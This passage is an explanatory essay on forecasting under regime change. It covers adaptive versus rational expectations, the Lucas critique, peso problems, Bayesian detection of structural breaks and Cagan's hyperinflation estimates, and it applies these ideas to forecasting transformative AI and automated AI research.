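# Forecasting Under Regime Change and Predicting Transformative AI

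## Adaptive expectations, rational expectations and changes of regime

Forecasting under regime change means predicting a quantity while the process that produces it may itself be changing. Economists have studied this problem mostly through inflation, where they dispute whether people form expectations by extending the past or by reasoning from whatever drives prices. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a version of the same problem, because many of their methods extend past trends, and AI systems have begun to do some of the research that produces those trends.

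In late 1923, German shops sometimes changed their prices three times a day, according to a cable in the Otago Daily Times, *The Sinking Mark* (1923). *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, by the economist Thomas Sargent (1982), reproduces the monthly index of wholesale prices, which stood near 100 in 1914, at 709 billion in October 1923 and at 72.57 trillion in November, a hundredfold rise in a single month. A forecaster who extended that trend by one more month would have predicted about 7,400 trillion for December. The actual figure was 126 trillion, and January's was lower, at 117 trillion. Speculators who bet on further depreciation made huge losses, as MoneyWeek recounts. The forecaster's data and arithmetic would have been correct, but the German government had changed how it financed itself, and past prices could not show that.

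### Regimes and breaks

Sargent distinguishes actions from regimes. An action is a single choice, such as a tax rate or a spending total for one quarter, and a regime is the rule by which a government keeps making such choices as conditions vary. The term extends easily to any process that generates a series of data, and a regime change is then a lasting change in that process rather than an unusual observation produced by the old one. A government that balances its budget once because of a windfall is still in the old regime, but one that gives up the power to pay its bills with new money has entered a new regime. Sargent admits that telling these cases apart in a real episode is "delicate", because the historian sees only actions, laws and speeches and has to infer the rule behind them.

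A regime change appears in data as a structural break. Stigler's (2009) lecture notes, *Regime switching models*, define this as an abrupt change in the relation being modelled, which can be in the intercept, the slope or the variance. The difference between a jump in level (the intercept) and a change of slope matters a great deal to forecasters. Suppose a quantity grows 10% a year. If it doubles overnight and then resumes growing 10% a year, a forecaster who applies the old growth rate to the new level is right again the following year. If growth instead rises to 30% and stays there, a forecaster who still projects 10% will find the outcome 18% above the forecast after one year and more than five times the forecast after ten.

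The first surprising observation looks much the same in either case, and much the same as noise. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, represents this uncertainty with a statistical model in which the average growth rate of a series occasionally shifts in discrete steps that the analyst does not observe. Hamilton's later survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016), connects such shifts with recessions, financial panics and currency crises, and suggests tipping points as one possible source.

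### The adaptive rule

Someone with adaptive expectations corrects each forecast by a fixed fraction of the last error:

new forecast = old forecast + λ × (last outcome − old forecast)

The fraction λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the forecaster never changes the forecast, and at 1 the forecaster repeats the last outcome. The example below uses λ = 0.5 for a person who starts out expecting inflation of 10% a month and then sees monthly inflation of 20%, 30% and 40%.

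| Month | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 40 | 17.5 | 31.25 |

The final figure is also the weighted average 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 10 = 31.25. Each month's outcome counts half as much as the next month's, and the original guess has the remaining weight. Substituting the rule into itself shows that, for any λ, the weights on past outcomes are λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on, starting with the most recent. A person who follows the rule therefore takes account of the whole past while remembering only one number.

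The errors in the table keep growing. If inflation kept rising by ten points a month, the error would level off at 10/λ, or 20 points, and never disappear. This is a good reason to apply the rule to a variable with no steady trend. For a series that grows, that variable is usually the growth rate.

The economist Milton Friedman used the scheme in 1956 to describe how consumers forecast their own incomes. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, a lesson from an online course in computational economics, explains that he justified it informally, as what seemed a plausible way to use past income.

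### Rational expectations

*Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) proposed the rival idea that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". A rational forecast in this sense equals the average outcome that the true process implies, given all the information available at the time.

Muth's own example is a market for a crop that nobody can store. Growers must decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. Measure everything as a distance from normal. Buyers take β fewer units for each unit that the price rises, growers plant γ more for each unit that the price they *expect* rises, and the weather adds a shock. Setting supply equal to demand gives

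price = −(γ/β) × expected price − (weather shock)/β

Suppose γ/β is 0.8 and one bad harvest pushes the price 10 above normal. Growers who expect that price to last will plant too much, and the next harvest will sell at 8 below normal. They will then cut back, the price will rise to 6.4 above normal, and the swings will keep shrinking. Anybody who knew the equation could forecast every swing and profit from it. Muth argues that such an insider could speculate, run a firm or sell forecasts until these profits disappeared. The normal price is the only expectation that matches the price it brings about on average, because an expected deviation x from normal satisfies x = −0.8x only when x is zero.

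People often take "rational" here to mean perfect foresight. Muth ruled that out in so many words, and added that firms need not all expect the same thing. His growers know nothing about next season's weather, so the price misses their forecast nearly every year. What the hypothesis requires is that the misses average out to zero and that nothing known at planting time could have predicted them. If a frost comes one year in five and lifts the price by 50, the rational forecast before the season is 10 above normal. It is wrong every single year: 10 too high in four years out of five, and 40 too low in the fifth. There is about an 11% chance of ten years without a frost, and over such a decade the forecasts would look stubbornly biased. (Put a change of regime in the place of the frost and this is what economists call the peso problem.)

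Muth used the rational expectations hypothesis to explain two survey findings. Average expectations in an industry were as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, but people generally underestimated how much things would change. A good forecast leaves out whatever nobody can foresee, so it should move less than the thing it forecasts. Underestimating change is therefore weak evidence of irrationality on its own.

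*Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) objected that the literature had been "strangely vague" about how people come to know the true process. Muth relied on competition to weed out bad forecasters, but how well that works depends on how costly and difficult it is to make good forecasts. The objection is strongest just after a regime change, when people have years of data from the old process and almost none from the new one.

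### When the two rules agree

In an earlier paper, from 1960, Muth asked what sort of series would make Friedman's adaptive rule the best possible forecast. His answer was a random walk observed with noise. Each step of a random walk is random, so the current value is the best prediction of all later ones. Econlib, an online economics library, gives daily stock prices as the standard example. When independent noise lasting one period is added to each observation, the forecaster has to judge how much of each surprise will persist. The best policy is to revise the forecast by a fixed fraction, λ, of each surprise.

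The best λ depends on how large the true steps are compared with the noise. If q is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise, it solves λ² = q(1 − λ). In QuantEcon's example, the noise has a standard deviation five times that of the steps, so q is 0.04 and λ is about 0.18. The latest four observations then carry a little over half the weight. With noise and steps of equal size, λ rises to 0.62, and with no noise it is 1, as in the plain random walk. The best forecast is also the same for every future date, which matters for long-range forecasting. An adaptive forecaster therefore projects a constant level or, when forecasting a growth rate, constant growth.

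The crop market gives the same result. If shocks are permanent, which Muth thought appropriate for departures of technology from its trend, the growers' rational forecast is exactly the adaptive rule, with λ = β/(β + γ), or 0.56 in the example above. So λ in this model depends on the slopes of supply and demand rather than on a fixed habit of mind, and it should change when the slopes do. This idea is an early form of the Lucas critique.

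Within one regime, then, watching people extrapolate does not reveal whether their expectations are adaptive or rational, because both kinds of forecaster can produce identical numbers for years. Their forecasts diverge when the regime changes, because the adaptive forecaster waits for errors to accumulate while the rational one can revise on news about the process itself. Sargent describes the same split over the inflation of the 1970s. On one view, inflation had momentum because firms and workers extrapolated it. On the other, they expected high inflation because the government's policies warranted it, and a sufficiently binding change of policy could end the inflation quickly.

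### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

Steady growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because equal distances stand for equal ratios. Extending the line therefore means forecasting that the growth rate will stay at its past average. This is roughly an adaptive forecast of the growth rate, since it uses only the series' own past. The German forecaster of November 1923, who expected another hundredfold month, was applying the adaptive rule to the growth factor with λ = 1.

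The weights do differ, perhaps unexpectedly, in that a fitted trend line gives little weight to the newest data. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is a weighted average of the growth rates between observations, with the most weight on the middle of the sample. With thirteen monthly observations, the newest of the twelve growth rates gets about 3% of the weight and each of the two middle ones more than 11%. Even the low λ of 0.18 gives the latest month far more weight, so someone who refits a trend line every month will be slow to notice a change in the growth rate.

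AI forecasters use this method routinely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes how the groups Epoch AI and METR track quantities such as training compute (the computation used to make a model) and extend the trends. METR's time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew roughly 10% a month. The RAND report notes that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" but has also done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips. Muth's result explains how both can be true, since something like the trend line is about the best forecast available when growth drifts slowly under a lot of noise. Real forecasters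 follow the adaptive rule only loosely, because they pick their own time windows and also use judgement about things like planned investment.

### Transformative AI and automated AI research

Many of these forecasters care about the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of several ways without matching people at everything. It would pass if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, on a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It would also pass if it could do, at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned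 more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it would pass if an AI-centred technology, such as autonomous weapons, were itself the main driver of the transition.

The definition is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to. Some forecasters use a numerical threshold, often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Economists have also started to use the term for a capability. The organisers of the conference behind Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* described it with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center". Here the term keeps Karnofsky's sense, a change in the economy and society. The choice affects forecast dates because the trend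 lines mostly plot capability, and economic change can come later. Sarma and colleagues point out that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of improving AI, which includes collecting data, inventing training methods and designing hardware. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, counts any use of AI that speeds up this work, from help with code to a process that AI systems drive from end to end.

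Automating AI research could be a regime change because people did the research for most of the period that the past data cover. The pace of progress depended on the number of researchers, their ideas and their compute. Once AI systems do a large share of the research, each improvement also strengthens the workforce that makes the next one. The growth rate, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart treats as constant, would then depend on how capable the systems already are. The extreme case is the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964.

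The use of AI in research may also turn out not to be a regime change. Toner and colleagues write that some observers compare AI tools, in research that people still direct, to modern programming languages, which also made researchers faster. Gains of that sort are already part of the old trend. The workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Bottlenecks might also limit the pace. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence.

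The comparison between a government's finances and a way of doing research is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of either literature, and it is weak in two respects. First, forecasts contribute to hyperinflation, because people who expect higher prices get rid of their money and so push prices up. Forecasts of AI progress can attract investment, but they do not themselves improve algorithms. Second, the German government published a dated decree, whereas the automation of research happens task by task, largely inside private companies.

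## Theory: why each rule fails when the regime changes

The adaptive rule fails because it adjusts too slowly. Suppose prices have risen 50% a month for so long that everybody expects 50%, and a reform then stops inflation immediately. A forecaster with λ = 0.2 expects 50% in the first month after the reform, 40% in the second, then 32%, 25.6% and 20.5%. After five months of stable prices, the forecast is still 50 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. A borrower charged interest at those expected rates for the five months would owe 4.2 times the original loan, even though prices had not risen.

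A larger λ would shorten the delay. With λ = 0.8, the forecast falls to 0.016% after five months. But in quiet times, a forecaster with a larger λ responds more to random fluctuations. If a series only fluctuates around a fixed level, the variance of the adaptive forecast is λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of the data, which is one ninth at λ = 0.2 and two thirds at λ = 0.8. Muth's formula gives the best compromise based on the size of past steps, but a reform is a much bigger step than any in the past data.

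Steady acceleration is worse than a single jump, because the error (the slope divided by λ) never goes away and its effects compound. Suppose a quantity's monthly growth rate rises by one percentage point each month, and a forecaster with λ = 0.2 currently expects 10% growth next month. The rule projects 10% for every later month too, but actual growth will be 15% next month, then 16%, 17% and so on. After a year the level will be about three times the forecast.

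### The Lucas critique

An alternative to smoothing past data is to model the economy. When Robert Lucas wrote *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), forecasters did this by fitting equations to historical data and using them to simulate untried policies. Lucas argued that the fitted numbers depended on the policy in force when the data were generated.

His clearest case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output to be high, and unemployment low, when inflation is high. In his model each seller sees the price of his own good and has to guess how much of a rise reflects general inflation and how much reflects stronger demand for that good in particular. Only the second is a reason to produce more. If prices rise by π on average, with random surprises around that average, total output follows

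output = trend + θβ × (inflation − π)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think the relative price of their own good has risen. Sellers attribute a fraction θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of a surprise price rise to their own market, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of general inflation around its average.

Take β = 1, τ² = σ² and average inflation of 2%. Then θ is 0.5, and an econometrician with plenty of data will find that output relative to trend is 0.5 × inflation − 1. A finance minister could conclude that 10% inflation would raise output to 4% above trend. But if the government raises inflation to 10% and people come to expect it, the constant changes from −1 to −5 and output returns to trend. Making inflation more erratic also flattens the curve. If σ² becomes nine times as large, θ drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The econometrician treated the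 slope and the constant as fixed, but they depend on π and σ², which describe the old policy.

More data from the old regime would not have helped, and neither would adding lagged inflation to the equation, as economists did to measure the "long-run" trade-off. If inflation is persistent, so that 60% of any rise carries over to the next period, the fitted coefficients in this example add up to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. This sum seems to show that permanently higher inflation raises output slightly forever, but it has no such effect in the model that generated the data. Tests using most of the big econometric models of the day had rejected the hypothesis of no long-run trade-off, and Lucas thought those tests were irrelevant.

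Such mistakes can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect investment, treating each credit as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to lapse has an extra reason to buy equipment now. Lucas calculated that, with a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation a year, a credit that comes often and never lasts would raise the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. With a more plausible pattern, in which the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was 4.5. Both ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic lag to reduce the second one somewhat. To estimate the effect of the actual 1962 credit, one would need to know what rule companies believed the government was following. Lucas thought this difficult and perhaps impossible, because the policy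 was new.

Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. Professional forecasters already adjusted the constants in their equations after a run of misses, which is roughly the adaptive rule applied to coefficients. Lucas compared this with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the coefficients follow a random walk. Forecasts in that model are good for the next quarter, but their uncertainty grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A good record one quarter ahead is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy ten years ahead, or next year under a different policy.

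Applying the critique to AI extends Lucas's argument. A growth rate fitted to AI progress while people did the research presumably depends on that way of doing research, much as the slope of the Phillips curve depends on σ². But the mechanism is different. In Lucas's examples, people behave differently because they expect a different future, whereas machines taking over research would change the production process. Lucas gives a reason for caution in a footnote, where he set such changes aside and suggested that a random walk probably describes technological change well. A random walk is as likely to step down as up, but AI systems that speed up their own improvement would push the growth rate in one direction.

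### The peso problem

Rational forecasters allow for a change of regime before it happens, as growers allow for a frost, and so they can look incompetent until it does. With a probability p that the regime changes next month,

forecast = (1 − p) × (outcome if the regime lasts) + p × (outcome if it changes)

If inflation is 50% a month and each month brings a 5% chance that a reform will cut it to zero, the rational forecast is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5%. Every month until the reform, inflation is 50% and the forecast is 2.5 points too low. In the month of the reform, the forecast is 47.5 points too high. The average error is 0.95 × 2.5 − 0.05 × 47.5 = 0. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso, whose forward price allowed for a devaluation long before it happened in 1976.

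A researcher who collects two years of these forecasts has a 29% chance of seeing no reform. In that case the forecasts will have been too low by 2.5 points on average. If inflation also has ordinary noise with a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of that average is about one point, and a textbook test will reject the hypothesis that the forecasters were rational. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, describes this as a small-sample problem. A reliable test would need many similar episodes, including some in which the feared or hoped-for event occurred.

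The gap between the rational forecast and the trend also widens with the horizon. The chance that the old regime lasts another twelve months is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the rational forecast of monthly inflation a year from now is 27%. Actual inflation will be about 50% or about zero, so for most decisions the two possibilities and their odds are more useful than the average.

In Obstfeld's own model, rational forecasts can get the direction of change wrong month after month. Traders think that the central bank may permanently expand the money supply, which would weaken the currency, and that the likely size of the expansion shrinks over time. Because of this risk, the currency trades at a discount and traders expect it to fall on average. Each month without an expansion, they lower their estimate of the risk and the currency rises. Obstfeld's regressions for four currencies between 1975 and 1985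 fit this pattern, in that forward prices were wrong on average about the direction of change, although he presented the peso problem as only one of three possible explanations.

Small persistent errors are easy to reconcile with rational forecasting, but large ones are not. This limits what the defence can excuse, even though an economist can always imagine a disaster that the forecasters had in mind and that did not occur. Suppose the forecasts in the example had been too low by 20 points every month instead of 2.5. To justify them, forecasters would have needed to see a 40% monthly chance of reform. The probability of twelve months without reform would then have been 0.2%, and it would be reasonable to conclude that they had misjudged the odds.

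The same difficulty arises when regimes come and go. In *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) study a variable that responds to shocks four times as strongly in one regime as in the other, with a 30% chance of switching each period. Forecasters know these facts and which regime they are in, but they still have to average over the two possible futures. If the strong regime continues, they will seem to have underreacted to the latest shock, and if it ends, they will seem to have overreacted. These errors cancel only over a long sample, and regime changes may be too rare for that to happen in the data economists have. Hajdini and Kurmann conclude that predictable errors alone cannot refute rational expectations, though not that the hypothesis is right. When they fitted a standard model of the American economy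 with shifts in monetary policy, the errors in surveys were not clearly more predictable than the model could produce, but its forecasts generally differed from those people gave.

### Revisions of a rational forecast

There is a related test that needs no outcomes at all. Consider successive forecasts of one fixed future event, such as inflation next December. If a forecaster already knows that next month's forecast will be higher, the reason for raising it is available today, and the forecast should go up today. Revisions of a rational forecast should therefore average zero, given what the forecaster knows when making it. In symbols,

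Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[y]] = Eₜ[y]

where Eₜ is the expected value given the information at time t. This is the law of iterated expectations.

The hyperinflation example satisfies this property. The forecast of inflation two months ahead is 50 × 0.95², or 45.1%. Next month, the forecaster will raise this to 47.5% if no reform has come (a 95% chance) or cut it to zero if one has (a 5% chance). The probability-weighted average of those two forecasts is also 45.1%.

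In January the forecast for December is 28.4%. If there is no reform, it rises to 29.9% in February and keeps rising until it reaches 47.5% in November. The chance of seeing all ten of these upward revisions in a row is 60%. The test is sound on average, but it can mislead anyone who applies it to a single run of forecasts when revisions in the other direction are rare and very large.

An adaptive forecaster violates the law more obviously. After the reform, the forecasts go from 50% to 40% to 32%, and anyone who understands the reform can predict the next one.

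### When the distribution itself shifts

Everything so far assumes that forecasters know the 5%. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) examine what remains of the theory when they don't. They discuss a standard proof in economics that if a forecast equals the expected outcome given today's information, its average error is zero. The proof is correct when the average is over today's distribution of outcomes, but tomorrow's outcome comes from tomorrow's distribution. If the mean moves from μₜ to μₜ₊₁ without warning, the error averages μₜ₊₁ − μₜ, and no amount of information about the old process will remove it.

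The law of iterated expectations fails for the same reason. Its proof multiplies the probabilities of today's events by the probabilities of tomorrow's events given today's, and gets the overall probabilities for tomorrow. This works only if the two sets belong to the same distribution. With a shift in between,

revision of the forecast = news + (new mean − old mean)

Unlike the news, the second term does not average zero. A forecaster who put no weight on a German reform in November 1923 had the whole second term in their error afterwards. The formula understates the problem, because it assumes that people learn the new mean at once. *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, a VoxEU article, applies the argument to DSGE models, the large models that central banks use. If their mathematics breaks down exactly when distributions shift, the article argues, they resemble a fire station that burns down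 whenever a fire breaks out.

Hendry and Mizon distinguish such shifts from two other kinds of surprise. "Intrinsic" unpredictability is ordinary randomness, like the roll of a die. "Instance" unpredictability is a rare and extreme draw from a known distribution, often called a black swan. A shift in the distribution itself is "extrinsic" unpredictability. The observations after the first extreme one distinguish a black swan from a shift. By Chebyshev's inequality, for any distribution with finite variance, a draw ten or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1%. Two such independent draws in a row have a probability of at most one in 10,000. After a shift, however, every observation looks extreme by the old standard.

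The theorem is close to a matter of definition, since a forecast that uses the wrong distribution will be biased. A defender of rational expectations can reply that a properly rational forecaster uses a distribution that includes the possible shifts, as in the peso example, and is then unbiased. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can know the odds of a shift. Hendry and Mizon think that they mostly cannot. They point to long-run changes that nobody could have predicted from earlier data, such as the rise in the average age of death from around 40 to around 80. They accept that foreseeing a shift is logically possible, because something causes it, and they suggest looking for the cause in legislation, financial innovation or technology.

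Knowing what causes a shift may not help to forecast it, because the cause may arrive at the same moment. Oil prices help to explain past inflation, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation itself, so adding them to the equation may not improve a forecast. Once a break has happened, a statistician can make the equation appear to fit very well by adding a term that begins on the right date. A model that accounts for every past break therefore offers little assurance about the next one.

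### How long it takes to notice

After an unforeseen shift, a forecaster has to learn about it from new data, and Bayes' rule gives the fastest possible way to do so. The forecaster starts with the odds that the process has changed and, after each observation, multiplies them by the probability of that observation under the new process divided by its probability under the old one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the evidence from each observation is added to a running total.

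Suppose a quantity used to average 10, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 5, and the new average is 15. A reading of 15 is 1.65 times as likely under the new average as under the old one, so it adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the average has changed. A reading of 10 subtracts 0.5, and a reading of 12.5 leaves the log-odds unchanged. Since readings now average 15, the average gain is 0.5 per reading. In general, it is half the square of the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation. A forecaster who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the average has changed has log-odds of −4.6 and needs about nine readings to reach even odds.

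| Shift ÷ noise | Average gain in log-odds per observation | Observations to even odds, from 1 to 99 | Observations to even odds, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 147 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the initial doubt. Halving the shift multiplies the delay by four, while going from 10% belief to 1% belief only doubles it. A forecaster who starts with exactly zero belief never learns, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The delay also varies by chance. After nine observations in the third row, the evidence averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3, so some forecasters will be convinced after four or five readings and others will still be waiting after fifteen.

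These figures apply to a change in average level, or to a change in growth rate when the noise is in growth itself. A change of slope is much easier to detect if the underlying line is smooth and the noise only blurs each reading, because the gap between the old line and the new one widens every period. A change of slope equal to a tenth of the noise takes about fourteen observations to bring odds of 1 to 99 to even. If the noise were in the growth rate, so that each disturbance stayed in the level for good, the same change would take more than nine hundred. After only a few new points, any claim that a trend has or has not changed slope therefore depends on an assumption about which kind of noise the series has.

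Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, applies the same updating to a real shift. American demand for money increased in the autumn of 1981, which tended to strengthen the dollar, and currency markets kept underestimating the dollar in the following years. Lewis assumed that traders were practically certain of the change by mid-1984 and used Bayes' rule to work backwards to their earlier beliefs. In one version of this calculation, traders gave the new process a probability below 1% until the autumn of 1982. That probability reached 55% in February 1983, fell to 11% in April and was 97% in August, nearly two years after the shift.

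During those months the traders made errors because they blamed too much of each surprise on temporary noise and expected too little growth in money demand later on. With cautious values for the other parameters, learning accounted for about half of the market's underestimate of the dollar. The exercise is a calibration, because the path of beliefs follows from the assumed end point. It also assumes that traders knew what the new process would be if it came. People who must learn the new average as well as whether the process has changed will usually need longer.

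### Changes without probabilities

Bayes' rule needs a description of the new regime, and the peso formula needs the odds of reaching it. Hamilton's 1989 switching model can be used to estimate both from data. It assumes that the chance of moving from one growth regime to another depends only on the current regime. An analyst who cannot observe the regime can still estimate the growth rates and switching probabilities by choosing the values that make the observed history most probable, and can then forecast by averaging over the regimes. Hamilton fitted the model to American output after the Second World War. The estimated shifts between positive and negative growth resembled the recessions economists already recognised, and a typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% loss in the level of output.

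The model works because recessions recur. Roman Frydman, an economist who has long criticised rational expectations, thinks that the important changes usually do not recur. *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman and Tabor, 2022) builds on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and true uncertainty, where they cannot. Frydman and Tabor point out that a switching model is as fixed as the models it replaces, because its set of regimes and the odds of switching between them never change. Nobody can estimate the timing or size of a change that has never happened before.

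Frydman and Tabor's evidence is American inflation since 1969. An equation that predicts each quarter's inflation from the previous quarter's has a persistence of about 0.9 if its coefficients are held constant, and it fails the usual statistical checks. It passes them when the coefficients can change at any date. Persistence is then about 0.5 for most of the period, and the coefficients do not seem to move back and forth between two or three settings. This supports the idea that the process was unstable, but it is weaker support for the claim that the changes were unforeseeable in principle, since two estimates from short periods will hardly ever coincide even if the regime is the same. Some of the periods between shifts last a single quarter, so they are hard to distinguish from unusual observations.

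Frydman and Tabor keep Muth's idea that forecasts should agree with the relevant theory, but assume that the unknown future coefficients lie within some range. The theory then yields a set of forecasts, one for each path the coefficients might take, and people may hold any of them. Mood and judgement can affect which one they choose without making them irrational.

Others think a probability is still worth having even when no past frequency supports it. The econometrician David Hendry has written that prior probabilities "cannot be formed in such a setting". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012), called this a "gratuitous swing" at Bayesian methods. Hendry also warns against priors that leave out breaks. That warning is easy to accept, because a Bayesian can include them. The harder problem is that the forecast then depends heavily on the probability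 assigned to a break, for which there may be little evidence.

In the hyperinflation example, suppose informed people disagree about whether the monthly chance of reform is 1% or 10%. Their forecasts of next month's inflation would be close, at 49.5% and 45%, but their forecasts of monthly inflation a year from now would be 44% and 14%. Another month without reform would do little to settle the disagreement, because it is only 1.1 times as likely if the monthly chance is 1% as if it is 10%.

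## How hyperinflations ended, and what people had expected

During a hyperinflation, the amount of money people hold reflects the inflation they expect, because they hold less when they expect it to lose value faster. Phillip Cagan relied on this in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation*, a 1956 study in a volume that Friedman edited. He collected monthly figures on prices and money for seven episodes, each running from the first month in which prices rose by more than 50% to the last such month before at least a year of slower inflation.

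His equation, in the notation of Nielsen (2008), in *On the Explosive Nature of Hyper-Inflation Data*, is

log(M/P) = −αE − γ

M is the stock of money and P the price level, so M/P, called real balances, is what the money will buy. E is the monthly inflation rate that people expect, in logarithms (0.69 means prices double), and α measures how strongly they react to it. Cagan put output and everything else into the constant γ, reasoning that they hardly matter during hyperinflation.

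Nobody recorded expected inflation, E, so Cagan assumed that people followed the adaptive rule, in a continuous form with speed β. A β of 0.2 closes about 18% of the gap between expected and actual inflation in a month, which corresponds to a λ of 0.18. For each episode he tried many values of β and kept the one that fit best.

| Episode | Prices multiplied by | Fastest monthly rise | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
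| Austria, Oct 1921–Aug 1922 | 70 | 134% | 8.55 | 0.05 |
| Russia, Dec 1921–Jan 1924 | 124,000 | 213% | 3.06 | 0.35 |
| Germany, Aug 1922–Nov 1923 | 10 billion | 32,400% | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Poland, Jan 1923–Jan 1924 | 699 | 275% | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| Hungary, Mar 1923–Feb 1924 | 44 | 98% | 8.70 | 0.10 |
| Greece, Nov 1943–Nov 1944 | 470 million | 85.5 million % | 4.09 | 0.15 |
| Hungary, Aug 1945–July 1946 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ % | 3.63 | 0.15 |

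With the German α, a rise in expected inflation from zero to 10% a month cuts real balances by about 41%. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in real balances in the worst case, Hungary in the 1920s, and for more than 99% in the best, Hungary in the 1940s. Cagan took this as proof that the demand for money is stable even in a hyperinflation, and BSI Economics' *The dynamics of hyperinflation* sums up his result the same way.

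The fit is weaker evidence about expectations, because Cagan chose β to fit the money data. Some of the values are also odd if read literally. At the speed he estimated for Austria, people would need 14 months to close half the gap between expected and actual inflation, but the Austrian hyperinflation lasted only 11 months.

### The months that Cagan left out

His German estimates stop in July 1923, four months before the inflation did, because the last months did not fit. Applying the rule with the German β to the wholesale price index gives an E of about 0.6 at the end of July and about 2.1 at the end of October. With α at 5.46, real balances should then have shrunk to less than a thousandth of their July level. They did not come close to shrinking that much, and towards the end of several of the hyperinflations they rose while inflation was still accelerating.

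Cagan attributed this to rumours of a currency reform. People who expect the government to stabilise the money soon have less reason to get rid of it, however fast prices rose last month. That is plausible, but it means people were looking ahead in the months just before the regime changed, which the adaptive rule does not allow. So the best-known evidence for adaptive expectations comes from samples that exclude those months.

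Nielsen has a different explanation, which does not require foresight. The logarithmic inflation rate is a poor measure of what it costs to hold money. If prices triple in a month, the rate is 1.1 and a banknote loses 67% of its value. If they rise 300-fold, the rate is 5.7 and the note loses 99.7%. The rate is five times as high, but the loss, which cannot exceed 100%, is only half again as large, so there is no reason for real balances to collapse a second time. Nielsen tested this on Yugoslavia, where prices rose by a factor of 1.6 × 10²¹ in the 24 months before a currency reform in January 1994. A linear equation using the loss instead of the inflation rate fitted the whole episode, including the final months. He left the German case for later work. If his result holds there too, the rise in real balances is weaker evidence of expected reform than Cagan thought, although a cost that has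 stopped rising does not by itself explain why people would hold more.

Nielsen's correction also bears on a puzzle about seigniorage, the revenue governments raise by printing money. On Cagan's estimates, a constant inflation of about 20% a month would have raised the most for Germany, yet prices there rose 322% a month on average. Cagan explained this by arguing that expectations lag, so a government can always raise more for a while by inflating faster than people expect. That would be a good argument for the adaptive rule if α were known precisely, but when Sargent re-estimated the German equation in 1977, he got an α of 5.97 with a standard error of 4.6, which is so wide that the revenue-maximising rate could be almost anything.

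### When the adaptive rule was the rational one

Muth had shown that the adaptive rule is the best forecast for a random walk observed with noise. Sargent and Wallace (1973), in *Rational Expectations and the Dynamics of Hyperinflation*, asked what a government would have to do for inflation to behave like that. The condition follows from Cagan's own equation. Take the change in it from one month to the next, substitute the adaptive rule for the change in E, and rearrange:

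inflation − last month's forecast = (money growth − last month's forecast + noise) / (1 − αλ)

The noise represents unpredictable shifts in the demand for money. For the forecast to be rational, the left side must be unpredictable. If αλ is below 1, this happens when the government expands the money supply at the rate of inflation people already expect, plus or minus random errors.

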